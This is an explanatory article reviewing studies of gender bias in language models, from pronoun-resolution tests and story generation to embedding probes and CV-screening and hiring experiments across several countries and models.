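$$\frac{P(\text{man}\mid\text{good doctor})}{P(\text{woman}\mid\text{good doctor})}=\frac{P(\text{man}\mid\text{doctor})}{P(\text{woman}\mid\text{doctor})}\times\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{male doctor})}{P(\text{good}\mid\text{female doctor})}$$

Women made up 38 per cent of US physicians in 2017, according to US labour statistics. If a model matched this figure and was equally likely to call male and female doctors good, men would make up 62 per cent of its good doctors, the same share as among all its doctors. If it were 1.5 times as likely to call a doctor good when the doctor was a man, men's share of the good doctors would rise to 71 per cent. So a model that makes most good doctors men shows bias about competence only if men's share is higher among its good doctors than among its other doctors.

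### Pronoun tests from 2018 to 2023

Early tests of the default used sentences in which a program has to work out whom a pronoun refers to, a task called coreference resolution. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) introduced 120 sentence templates about 60 occupations, known as Winogender schemas. In one, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late". The pronoun has to mean the paramedic, whether it is "she" or "he". In the companion sentence the person is "already dead", so the pronoun has to mean the passenger. Crowd workers gave the intended answer 94.9 per cent of the time.

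Three widely used programs were much less reliable. Swapping "he" and "she" changed the answer in 68 per cent of sentence pairs for a program built on hand-written rules, 28 per cent for a statistical one and 13 per cent for a neural network. All three matched "he" with the job title more often than they matched "she" with it.

The three programs used the same list of how often nouns had appeared as male or female in web news. In that list, only 9.2 per cent of mentions of "doctor" were female. The figure for "manager" was 5.18 per cent, although women were 38.5 per cent of American managers. None of the programs treated any manager as a woman.

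Zhao, Wang and colleagues published a similar test, WinoBias, in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018). A typical sentence is "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients", where "she" refers to the physician. On a standard accuracy score out of 100, three programs averaged 21.1 points higher when the right answer fitted the stereotype than when it went against it. However, the sentences are deliberately hard. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders in ordinary documents, which contain more clues, the best program's score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9.

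Both teams warned that a program could pass their test and still be biased. Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) reported in *WinoPron* that the Winogender sentences contained typing errors and that some templates broke the test's own rules. The test also treated forms such as "he" and "him" as interchangeable, although every program the researchers tried had more trouble with "him".

By 2023 the earlier test sentences had been public for years, so chatbots had probably seen them in training. Kotek, Dockum and Sun therefore wrote new ones for *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023), including "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", where "she" could be either person. Each sentence had four versions, with the two jobs in either order and with either pronoun. A model that always picks the subject of the sentence, or always picks the nurse because nurses have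 less power, gives the same answer for "he" and "she", so an answer that changes with the pronoun shows that the model is using gender.

Four chatbots of that year did change their answers with the pronoun. With "she", they were 6.8 times as likely to choose the stereotypically female job as the male one, and with "he", 3.4 times as likely to choose the stereotypically male job. They pointed out the ambiguity only 5 per cent of the time. Yet when names made clear who was who, as in "Mary, the doctor", and "John, the nurse", the chatbots followed the names in at least 97 per cent of cases.

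Choosing the nurse for "she" is a reasonable guess. In the 2017 statistics, women were 90 per cent of nurses and 38 per cent of physicians. If the doctor and the nurse are equally likely to be late, "she" is the nurse with a probability of about 70 per cent, and "he" is the doctor with a probability of about 86 per cent. Someone who knew these figures and had to name one person would choose the nurse for "she" every time. Kotek and colleagues report that the chatbots' choices matched people's perceptions of the jobs better than they matched official statistics, and exaggerated the gender skew in both. The more obvious fault is that the chatbots answered without mentioning that the sentence was ambiguous.

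### More women, in much the same order

Asking a model for a story shows which gender it gives a character by default, without a puzzle about pronouns. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* tested ten models available by early 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model wrote 75 story openings for each of 106 occupations, and the prompt asked for the main character's full name. Software inferred the character's gender from the name, and its results matched a human reader's on 98.8 per cent of a sample of 3,000 stories.

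Women typically made up 65 to 80 per cent of the characters, and more in some models. Across the ten models together, women were at least 80 per cent of the characters in 35 occupations, while men were at least 80 per cent in only five. Lawyers were mostly women, although people rate the occupation as slightly male. In GPT-2 XL, which predates routine post-training, 82 per cent of the characters were men.

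The ranking of the jobs changed far less. The researchers compared it with workforce shares and with people's ratings of how male each job seemed, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For GPT-4o, tau was 0.54 with the workforce shares and 0.57 with the ratings. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.57 means that the model and the raters put 78 per cent of pairs of jobs in the same order. In all ten models, the ranking from the stories was closer to the ratings than to the workforce shares.

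As with Google News, the workforce figures are at a disadvantage in that last comparison because official job categories are broad, and the gap for GPT-4o is small anyway. The evidence is stronger that a model can make most of its lawyers women and still rank jobs from female to male much as people do. Post-training likewise led the OLMo models to write about more women, but they still made most carpenters men.

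### Ten newer models with different biases

In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) tested ten models that nine companies released between April 2025 and June 2026, and found that the models did not all share the lean towards women seen in these results.

The first experiment used sentences written in the style of a young child, with spelling mistakes, about toys such as a doll called Molly or a Superman action figure. Each model had to imagine the writer and give a name, an age and a gender. The index in the table is 0 if a model always gave the stereotyped gender and 1 if it always gave the opposite one, with a non-binary writer counting as half. In the second experiment, the models rated their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), that it is acceptable to abuse a woman, or a man, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

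| Model | Departure from stereotype, "girl" sentences | Departure from stereotype, "boy" sentences | Abuse of a woman acceptable | Abuse of a man acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.158 | 0.198 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.075 | 0.085 | 5.32 | 7.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.065 | 0.275 | 1.48 | 7.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.311 | 0.013 | 4.87 | 7.00 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.158 | 0.391 | 4.12 | 4.78 |
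| GPT-5.5 | 0.098 | 0.093 | 1.04 | 6.10 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0.160 | 0.135 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.315 | 0.038 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.250 | 0.000 | 1.00 | 7.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.115 | 0.120 | 4.79 | 5.06 |

Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 attributed "boy" sentences to girls more often than "girl" sentences to boys. Earlier GPT models had shown the same asymmetry. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 did the reverse, and Qwen never attributed a "boy" sentence to a girl. The other five models showed no significant difference. The Claude Sonnet result loses significance without the three pairs of control sentences that explicitly state the writer's gender.

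The asymmetry measures only which stereotype a model breaks more often. Every index in the table is below 0.5, so all ten models followed both stereotypes more often than they broke them. GPT-5.5 counts as balanced because it broke the stereotype about as rarely for girls as for boys.

The ratings of violence were more consistent in direction. Six models rated the abuse of a man as significantly more acceptable than the abuse of a woman, and none rated it as significantly less acceptable. The difference was over five points for GPT-5.5 but about a quarter of a point for Claude Fable 5. None of these results concern doctors or any other kind of work, but they show that "chatbots favour women" and "chatbots favour men" are both poor generalisations, because which sex is favoured depends on the model and the task.

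### More men in Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from English. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States about 12 occupations and 10 household activities. Respondents rated whether men or women most often did each one in their country, on a five-point scale from −2 (almost always men) to +2 (almost always women). The researchers then asked eight models the same question, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and three models adapted for India, Kenya or Nigeria. In a separate test, the models wrote scripts and other media about a person in each role, from prompts that didn't mention gender.

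When asked directly, the models gave answers close to those of local people, with an average correlation of 0.81 for the five models not adapted to a particular country. In the scripts, the same roles shifted towards men by 0.72 points on the scale. For those five models, the average share of men rose from about 44 per cent in the direct answers to 66 per cent in the scripts. Among people who cook, the share of men was 16 per cent in the models' direct answers and 79 per cent in the scripts. The percentages for direct answers are approximate because Kazemi and colleagues had to assume, for example, that "most often men" means 75 per cent.

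The language of the prompt made a large difference. For characters from India, Kenya and Nigeria, the shift was small and not statistically significant in English. It was four to six times as large in Hindi and Yoruba, and about twice as large in Swahili. Hausa, the other Nigerian language tested, showed no shift. Grammar alone doesn't explain this pattern. Hindi verbs mark gender, which might encourage a masculine default, but the shift also grew in Yoruba and Swahili, which have no separate words for "he" and "she". Hausa does have separate words, yet it showed no shift.

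Kazemi and colleagues suspect that the models have learned from film and television, where about three in four characters are men. UlizaLlama3, the model for Kenya, was the only one whose scripts shifted towards women. This fits an explanation based on training text, since its developers had fine-tuned it on conversations mostly with pregnant women and new mothers. Film and television might also explain why a model can report who does a job and then cast someone else in a script, since a script is more like other scripts than like a labour survey.

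The study that found the male shift differs from *More Women, Same Stereotypes* in more than language, so their results may not conflict. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* asked for a named character in a story and read the gender from the name. The other study specified a nationality, included housework, and used another language model to read the gender from the whole script. A developer who tests a chatbot only with English stories could conclude that it favours women and then release it in Hindi, where it may favour men.

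### The surgeon riddle and its altered versions

The riddle of the surgeon who is the injured boy's mother has long been used to test whether people assume a surgeon is a man. *Breaking Away From the Male Stereotype of a Specialist* explains why the riddle is difficult, using a version in which a "specialist" replaces the surgeon. The specialist's gender isn't stated, but many readers assume a man, and the story then contradicts itself because the boy's father is dead.

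Chatbots solve the original riddle easily, but this proves little because the riddle and its answer appear together all over the web. Altered versions reveal more. The AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, describes a version in which researchers stated that the surgeon was the boy's father. Some models still answered that the surgeon must be his mother. In a conversation shared from Mistral AI's chatbot, a user described an "emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father". The chatbot answered that the surgeon was the mother and added that the riddle exposes gender bias.

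This mistake is almost the opposite of assuming that surgeons are men, since the chatbot makes the surgeon a woman when the text plainly contradicts this. The model most likely repeats the answer to a famous riddle because the altered version closely resembles it, without accounting for the changes. The mistake is therefore poor evidence of which gender the model associates with surgeons.

Models still made this mistake in mid-2026. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested state-of-the-art models on pairs of riddles, each made up of a real riddle that needs an inventive solution and a version with one detail changed so that it needs only a literal reading. People tended to read the real riddles too literally and miss the trick, while the models tended to find a trick in the altered ones, where there was none. Because this result is about riddles in general, a correct answer to the altered surgeon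 riddle would show careful reading rather than a lack of gender bias.

### Older evidence on praise and skill

Researchers have tested the link between gender and merit less often, and some early tests measured something only loosely related to skill. In *Good Secretaries, Bad Truck Drivers?*, Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi (2019) used programs that estimate how likely a sentence is to be positive. They wrote 800 plain statements about people in 20 professions, like "This woman is a doctor", half about women and half about men. Two simpler programs rated the sentences about women as more positive, by 0.035 and 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1. BERT, a larger language model from Google, rated the sentences about men as more positive, by 0.040.

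Whether BERT scored sentences about women or men higher depended on the job. When "person" replaced the profession, the sentences about women scored higher by 0.039. Among the professions, women's scores were highest relative to men's for pilots and lowest for flight attendants, so BERT did not simply give higher scores to people in jobs typical of their gender. A high score also reflects positive tone, which is different from competence. The two simpler programs rated secretaries highly partly because their training data, a set of film reviews, included praise for the 2002 film *Secretary*.

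Reference letters come closer to a judgment of skill. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* summarises a 2023 study in which Wan and colleagues had ChatGPT and Alpaca, an open model, write recommendation letters for men and women. The letters more often described women as kind or great to work with, and men as experts or standouts. Both descriptions are favourable, but an employer looking for an expert would learn less about a woman's ability from her letter.

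Stories about doctors provide the most direct comparison between a doctor and a good doctor. *Gender Representation of Health Care Professionals in Large Language Model–Generated Stories* analysed 43,200 stories about doctors and surgeons written by four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The prompts also specified the character's personality or seniority. Women were least common when the prompt called the doctor "incompetent", "arrogant" or "angry", or used another unflattering word. They were more common when it described the doctor as conscientious, agreeable or open to new ideas. The second ratio in the equation above therefore favoured women in these models, at least for these words.

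Describing doctors and surgeons as more senior had the opposite effect. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 portrayed fewer of them as women, and Google's Gemini Pro did the same for doctors. That could still follow from head counts, because women were a smaller share of the people who trained as doctors decades ago, but head counts cannot explain why an incompetent doctor was more often a man.

### Judged competence inside three models

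A model might rate women and men differently without showing it in the text it writes. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) looked for such a difference in the internal numbers of three small open models: two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion.

They began with two sets of sentences that had nothing to do with any particular job. In one set the user sounds like an expert ("I've studied this topic in depth for years"), and in the other like a beginner. They recorded the vector that a middle layer of the model computes for each sentence and subtracted the beginners' average from the experts':

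$$\vec{e}=\operatorname{mean}(\vec{h}_{\text{expert}})-\operatorname{mean}(\vec{h}_{\text{novice}})$$

The result is an expertise direction, found in much the same way as the gender direction in a word embedding. A user's expertise score is the position of the model's internal state along this direction. To check that the direction affects the model's answers, Fuentes and Mueller added it to the internal state or subtracted it while the model answered questions. Adding it made the answers harder to read, as if written for an expert, and subtracting it made them easier.

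They then gave the models 2,000 work questions from 20 professions, each followed by a remark such as "For reference, I'm a woman, and I'm a developer." The scores were sensible in most respects. Adults scored higher than children, and users with a relevant profession scored higher than those with an unrelated one. College graduates scored higher than people who had not attended college, except in the smallest model.

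The gender result is less clear. The paper's discussion lists gender among the attributes that affect the internal score but not the answers. But the summary of the main results reports no significant differences by gender or race, and the discussion's specific examples concern race and income. When Fuentes and Mueller combined gender with race, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model gave Black and Hispanic women higher scores than other groups and white men considerably lower ones. Gaps between women and men within a single profession varied by model and profession, and across 60 model-profession combinations, some gaps would appear by chance.

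A second task used 111 CVs for an IT job, each with a name that suggested the candidate's gender and race. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma model gave average expertise scores of 67.22 to white women, 67.28 to white men, 67.16 to Black women and 67.01 to Black men. The models' hiring recommendation rates did not differ significantly either. The score is a doubtful measure of competence in Llama 3, which often gave higher scores to candidates it rejected than to those it accepted.

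The study looked for hidden bias with a method sensitive enough to detect a user's age and profession, and found no clear sign that the three models represent men as more competent. This does not prove that the models treat women and men alike. All three are small, and a single direction may miss part of what a model has learned about skill.

### Stereotypes in word-sorting tasks

Other researchers look for hidden associations in what a model writes. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, began with tests that GPT-4 passed. When questions gave too little information to single out a person, for example, it correctly answered "not enough info" 98 per cent of the time. They then adapted the Implicit Association Test, a psychological sorting task that also inspired WEAT. They gave the model a list of words and told it to write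 one of two names or labels after each, instead of timing its answers.

The score is the share of one group's words that fit its stereotype, plus the same share for the other group, minus 1. A score of 0 means no stereotype, and 1 means every word fits. In a typical answer, GPT-4 sorted fourteen school subjects between "girl" and "boy". Five of the girl's seven were arts or humanities and five of the boy's seven were sciences, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. The exceptions were biology and chemistry, which it gave to the girl, and philosophy and history, which it gave to the boy.

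Bai and colleagues ran tests of this kind for 21 stereotypes on eight chatbots, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and found bias in 19. The science stereotype appeared in all eight models. Larger models tended to show stronger associations, perhaps only because they had learned more about the culture described in their training text.

The main objection is that anyone who knows the stereotypes can sort words by them, whether or not they believe them, and the task offers no option such as "neither". Psychologists have had the same argument about people. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the long dispute over what the human test measures and notes that its scores correlate only weakly with the attitudes people report. On one view, the associations reflect regularities in a person's surroundings more than personal prejudice,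 which would fit a language model particularly well. The same paper reports that reasoning before answering reduces these biases in models, but only selectively.

Bai and colleagues answered the objection with a second set of tasks that required the model to make a decision. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then had to assign one to lead a workshop on weddings and the other a workshop on management. Across the eight models, decisions went against the disadvantaged group significantly more often than half the time. In the tests of gender, the models tended to choose men to lead career workshops, to be leaders and to study science. According to Bai and colleagues, the word-sorting scores predicted these decisions better than embedding-based measures did.

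This is evidence that the associations extend beyond lists of words. But the researchers tailored each decision to the association they had just tested, and the model still had to give one role to each person, which is the feature critics object to. The researchers respond that hidden bias in people shows up best when someone compares two candidates, and employers do often have to choose between two people. The biases in the decisions were also weaker than those in the word lists, and the models refused to answer about a fifth of the time. A model that chooses Ben for the management workshop might not rate Julia's work as worse. Testing that would take an experiment that gives both of them the same record and changes only the name.

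## Do these associations change decisions about real people?

When researchers give a language model the same job application twice, once as a woman's and once as a man's, the model often treats the two slightly differently. Which application does better depends on the occupation, the model and the form of the question. Nearly all the applicants in these experiments are invented, so the results show what hiring software might do to real people but are weak evidence of how often it has done so.

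### From a biased vector to a biased decision

A program can have a stereotype in its vectors and still treat women and men alike. Software that sorts CVs takes in word vectors and learns from examples which features predict a good candidate. If gender doesn't help predict who is a good candidate in those examples, training can leave the gender component with almost no influence on the result. A program with fairly neutral vectors can also learn a bias from its examples.

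In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained hundreds of models in English and Spanish, some to work out whom a pronoun refers to and others to detect hate speech. They compared the bias in each model's embedding with the bias in its answers and found no reliable correlation that held across the tasks and languages. An employer therefore can't tell from an embedding's high WEAT score for science and arts words whether a program built on that embedding would turn women down.

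Neither task was hiring, though, and some hiring software relies much more directly on vectors. It converts the job description and every CV into vectors and ranks the CVs by their cosine similarity to the job description, much as in Bolukbasi and colleagues' thought experiment about John's and Mary's web pages. In research publicised by the University of Washington (2024), Kyra Wilson and WEAT co-inventor Aylin Caliskan tested three embedding models this way, varying the names on the CVs. The models significantly favoured women's names in only 11 per cent of the tests, and favoured men's names or showed no clear difference in the rest. CVs with Black men's names did worst, a harm that Wilson said was not necessarily visible from race or gender alone.

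Some of this may come from how common the names are. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, notes that a name's frequency in the corpus also affected which CVs these models selected. Word frequency also distorts gender scores in word2vec, so it is a plausible cause here. An applicant with a rare name can lose an interview whether the cause is gender or word frequency.

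### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known case of a biased hiring program is an experimental tool that Amazon built to rate job applicants and later abandoned, as Reuters reported in October 2018. Amazon had trained the tool on CVs it had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had noticed that the tool did not rate candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

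Amazon edited the program to treat such terms as neutral, but could not rule out that it would find other ways to sort candidates by gender. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, while Reuters' sources said recruiters had looked at its recommendations but had not relied on them alone. So it is unclear whether the tool kept anyone from being hired.

The Amazon case is also only a partial guide to language models, whose decisions need to be tested separately. Amazon's program learned from one company's applicants, whereas a chatbot learns from a huge general corpus and then goes through post-training, which in the OLMo models made women appear more often in the output.

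### Experiments in which women came out ahead

An and colleagues (2025; summarised in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*) had five models score about 361,000 invented CVs, with work experience, education and skills assigned at random. Compared with white men, white women scored 0.223 points higher, Black women 0.379 points higher and Black men 0.303 points lower. All five models favoured women and marked down Black men, though by different amounts, in both male-dominated and female-dominated occupations. An and colleagues estimate that such gaps could change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points at a certain cut-off.

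Rozado gave 22 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. Then he swapped the names and asked again. A model that based its choice only on the CVs' contents would choose the same CV both times, so it would choose the woman exactly half the time.

The models chose the woman in 56.9 per cent of 30,690 decisions. They judged each pair of CVs twice, with the genders swapped the second time. If the same CV won both times, each gender got one win, so only pairs in which the same gender won twice moved the total away from 50 per cent. The share of pairs in which the woman won twice was therefore about 14 percentage points higher than the share in which the man did. All 22 models favoured women by a statistically significant margin. Women also led in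 all 70 professions, though their lead among carpenters could have been due to chance.

The models also chose the candidate listed first in the prompt in 63.5 per cent of decisions, so the order of the two CVs mattered more than gender. Adding pronouns such as "she/her" or "he/him" after a name raised a candidate's share of the choices to 53 per cent. These results suggest that the models often had no strong preference between two similar CVs, and that small cues determined their choice.

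A further test supports this reading. When Rozado asked the models to rate each CV alone, from 1 to 10, women's average rating was only 0.09 standard deviations higher than men's, and no single model showed a significant gap. Two candidates with nearly equal ratings can still have quite unequal chances when a model must pick one, because a slight preference is enough to break a tie.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared yes-or-no decisions about male and female candidates for thirteen models, some from 2026. It reports that ten models had a higher rate of yes decisions for women, by between 0.18 percentage points for Gemma-4-31B and 5.80 for Claude 3 Haiku. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men, by 1.92 points.

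In An and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo had favoured women. OpenAI released several versions of that model, and the two teams used different CVs and questions, so neither result need be a mistake. But the preference reversed between two reasonable tests, so it is not a stable property of the model. In the experiment where the model favoured men, its answer was yes for only the man in 1,750 pairs and for only the woman in 827. With a gap of 1.92 points, those counts imply about 48,000 pairs in total, so the answer changed with the candidate's gender in roughly one pair in twenty.

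### Job advertisements from India

In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) took 332,044 real English-language job advertisements from an Indian government portal and, without using CVs, asked six mid-sized open models whether "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", both equally qualified, should get an interview. Their summary says that most of the models tended to favour men, but the counts are more mixed, especially if we include the check in which they listed "Ms." before "Mr."

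| Model | Women chosen, "Mr." first | Women chosen, "Ms." first | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 87.3% | 99.2% | 93% |
| Llama 3 | 73.2% | 99.5% | 86% |
| Granite 3.1 | 61.3% | 79.6% | 70% |
| Ministral | 1.4% | 99.9% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 | 41.0% | 41.1% | 41% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 17.3% | 19.6% | 18% |

Ministral chose almost no women in one order and almost no men in the other, so its answers provide almost no evidence about gender bias. Of the remaining five models, three favoured women in both orders and two favoured men. An employer who tested Ministral in only one order could have reported extreme discrimination against women or against men, depending on the order used.

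The wage data support the claim about men better. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted each model's cut-off so that it chose women for half of all postings, then compared wages in the roughly one-third of postings that advertised them. Most models picked women for the lower-paid jobs. The wage gap was about 9 per cent for Llama 3.1 and 57 per cent for Ministral, though Ministral's figure deserves little weight because of how the model responded to word order. Llama 3 instead picked women for jobs that paid about 16 per cent more.

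With the same adjustment, they measured how far the models sorted women and men into different occupations, using the index of dissimilarity:

$$D=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{o}\left|\frac{N_o^{f}}{N^{f}}-\frac{N_o^{m}}{N^{m}}\right|$$

For each occupation *o*, the formula compares its share of the postings for which the model chose a woman with its share of those for which it chose a man. The index is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no occupation appears in both. It ranged from 21 per cent for Granite and Qwen to 38 per cent for Gemma. For Gemma, this means that 38 per cent of the women chosen would have had to move to other occupations to match the distribution of the men. Gemma also chose women most often, so a model can favour women overall and still sort jobs strongly by gender.

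Llama 3.1, the steadiest model, chose men more often for construction work and women more often for personal care. Words about coding, hardware, night shifts and frequent travel in the advertisements were associated with men, and words about writing, empathy and flexible hours with women. In about 2 per cent of the postings, the discrimination started with the employer, who asked for a man or a woman. Llama 3.1 chose the requested gender in 87 per cent of the postings that asked for men and 90 per cent of those that asked for women.

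In this experiment, the model was told only the candidates' titles and that they were equally qualified. A real CV would provide much more information. The forced choice is therefore better evidence of which gender a model links with a job than of how it would rate two actual applications.

### The Bocconi study

*Automating inequality?*, a study by researchers at Bocconi University in Milan, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026. It covers both writing and reading CVs, because applicants now use chatbots for the first and employers use them for the second. *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024) had registered the plan two and a half years earlier, with three conditions in which the model is told that the job seeker is a woman, told that he is a man, or not told the job seeker's gender. Registering a plan makes it harder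 to pick a comparison after seeing the results, but the six models in the published study are newer than the plan, so the researchers must have chosen them later.

*Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026) describes a study of four American models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1), the French Mistral Large 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek 3.2. The models wrote 35,280 CVs for 98 occupations in the American labour market, or sixty per model for each occupation. The researchers varied the job seeker's gender, kept the other conditions the same, and then had the models score the candidates and suggest a salary.

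| Measure | Women compared with men |
|---|---|
| Score, all occupations together | Almost no difference |
| Score, occupations with at most 10% women | About 2.7% lower |
| Score, occupations with more than 80% women | Higher by about the same amount |
| Chance of passing the first selection, occupations with under 10% women | 4.8 percentage points lower |
| Recommended salary, average | 1.6% lower |

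The models disadvantaged women in occupations where few women work and men in occupations where few men work. These effects cancelled out in the average, so an auditor who looked only at the overall score would have passed all six models.

The effect on shortlisting came from a simulation, which shows how a small difference in scores can matter near a cut-off. In an invented example, men's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, and an employer interviews everyone who scores above 88.4, which includes 20 per cent of the men. If women's scores have the same spread but a mean 2.7 per cent lower, at about 77.8, only 14.5 per cent of the women get an interview. The difference of about two points in the average excludes more than a quarter of the women who would otherwise have been interviewed. The loss would be smaller if scores were more widely spread.

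The salary gap did not cancel out in the same way. When the prompt stated the candidate's gender, the models recommended lower salaries for women. On a salary of 5,000 dollars a month, the difference averaged about 79 dollars and reached about 186 dollars in occupations where the actual pay gap is especially large. When the prompt gave a male or female first name instead, five of the six models still recommended less for women in the occupations with a large pay gap, but GPT 5.4 recommended more.

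The Bocconi team separated two ways a woman could end up with a lower score. One was the gender label, since the models sometimes scored an identical document differently when the researchers changed "woman" to "man". The other was the text of the CV, since the models had written different CVs for women and men. Women's CVs more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion.

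These differences in wording remained after the removal of names, pronouns and other direct references to gender. A program trained on the edited text could tell with 81 per cent accuracy whether a model had written a CV for a woman or a man. Hiding the applicant's name, a common precaution, is therefore much less effective if the chatbot that wrote the CV had information about the applicant's gender. When Rozado replaced the names in his experiment with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", and balanced the labels, the models chose women and men equally often, but his CVs came from prompts that asked for no gender cues.

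### Telling the model to be fair

The Bocconi team also tested adding an instruction to the prompt, probably the first remedy an employer would try. Asking the models to be gender-neutral changed almost nothing. Asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20 per cent, the business-school professor Carlos Carrasco Farré says in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026). That increase is over seven times the largest gap the instruction might have been meant to correct, and it occurred regardless of occupation, including where women already had the advantage.

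Detailed information about a candidate's education and experience made the CVs the model wrote for women and men more alike, presumably because it had fewer gaps to fill, but the bias in scoring remained.

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also found that a prompt could greatly change how often a model chose women. Llama 3.1 chose women for 11 per cent of the jobs when prompted to be disagreeable and for more than 95 per cent when prompted to be highly open to experience, though neither prompt mentioned gender. The disagreeable version also refused more often to choose, on the ground that the choice would be discriminatory. It is hard to see how an employer could set a fair level by instruction when unrelated instructions have effects this large.

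### Does the type of job explain the conflicting results?

Carrasco Farré argues that the Bocconi result explains why earlier studies contradicted one another. If models favour the majority gender in each occupation, a study of truck drivers will find a bias towards men, a study of nurses will find a bias towards women, and a study of both may find no overall bias.

A simple equation helps to separate what this can explain from what it can't. Let *G* be women's advantage over men in an occupation, and *s* the share of women who work in it:

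$$G = a + b\,(s-0.5)$$

Here *a* is the advantage in an occupation with equal numbers of women and men, and *b* is how strongly the advantage follows the gender mix of the occupation's workforce. Carrasco Farré's explanation is that *b* is positive and that studies differ in their mix of occupations. This explanation works only if *a* is close to zero, as it appears to be in the Bocconi data.

Several studies found gender bias that fits occupational stereotypes. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) generated more than 14,000 synthetic CVs representative of the Mexican labour market, in six occupational categories, and changed only the name and stated gender. For jobs such as truck driver, female candidates scored higher when relabelled as men, while for nursing and primary school teaching, male candidates scored higher when relabelled as women. Rozado cites a 2024 test of ChatGPT by Louis Lippens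 that found gender bias in gender-atypical jobs. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi cite a 2024 study by Johann Gaebler and colleagues in which models rated women higher for school-teaching posts.

| Study | What the model had to do | Jobs done mostly by men | Jobs done mostly by women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bocconi | Score one CV | Men ahead | Women ahead |
| Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa | Score one CV | Men ahead | Women ahead |
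| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | Choose "Mr." or "Ms." | Women chosen less often | Women chosen more often |
| Rozado | Choose one of two CVs | Women ahead | Women further ahead |
| An and colleagues | Score one CV | Women ahead | Women ahead |

Rozado's results fit only partly. The models chose women more often in professions with more women, with a correlation of 0.48, so *b* was positive. But they also favored women in the professions with the fewest women, so *a* was well above zero, and no mix of occupations could have produced an advantage for men. An and colleagues' results fit even less well, because women had the advantage in both kinds of job.

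Much of the apparent conflict over which sex the models favour comes from comparing small gaps in scores with the larger gaps that a forced choice produces. The models Rozado tested clearly favoured women when choosing between two CVs, but only negligibly when scoring each CV alone. The Bocconi study also used scores and found an average gap close to zero, so the two studies hardly disagree on the average gap when the task is the same. An and colleagues, who also used scores, found differences of a fraction of a point.

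The results still conflict for male-dominated jobs, where women scored higher in An and colleagues' experiment and lower in the Bocconi and Mexican ones. The models may explain this, since An and colleagues' experiment included GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the Bocconi team used models from late 2025 and 2026, apart from Llama 3.3. GPT 5.4's reversal with names suggests that the cue for gender may matter too. Running the Bocconi prompts on An and colleagues' CVs, with the same models, would show which difference is responsible.

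Until someone does this, the better-supported finding is that models tend to treat women more favourably relative to men as the share of women in the job rises. This pattern appears in four of the five studies in the table, in three countries' labour markets. Which sex is favoured overall varies too much with the model and the task to support a general claim.

### When ChatGPT invents the career

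In their 2025 study of age and gender, Guilbeault and colleagues found that images showed women as younger than men. They also had ChatGPT write tens of thousands of CVs for people with typically female or male names in 54 occupations. ChatGPT made the women younger and less experienced than the men. When it evaluated CVs, it rated older men as the better applicants.

Part of that rating could be a sensible response to the longer careers that ChatGPT had invented for the men. This harm therefore depends on how much the model invents. Someone who asks for help with a CV normally supplies the dates of their degree and jobs, and the Bocconi result on detailed information suggests that the differences in content would then shrink. The experiment is more worrying when the model has to fill gaps, such as when it drafts a profile of the ideal candidate from a job title.

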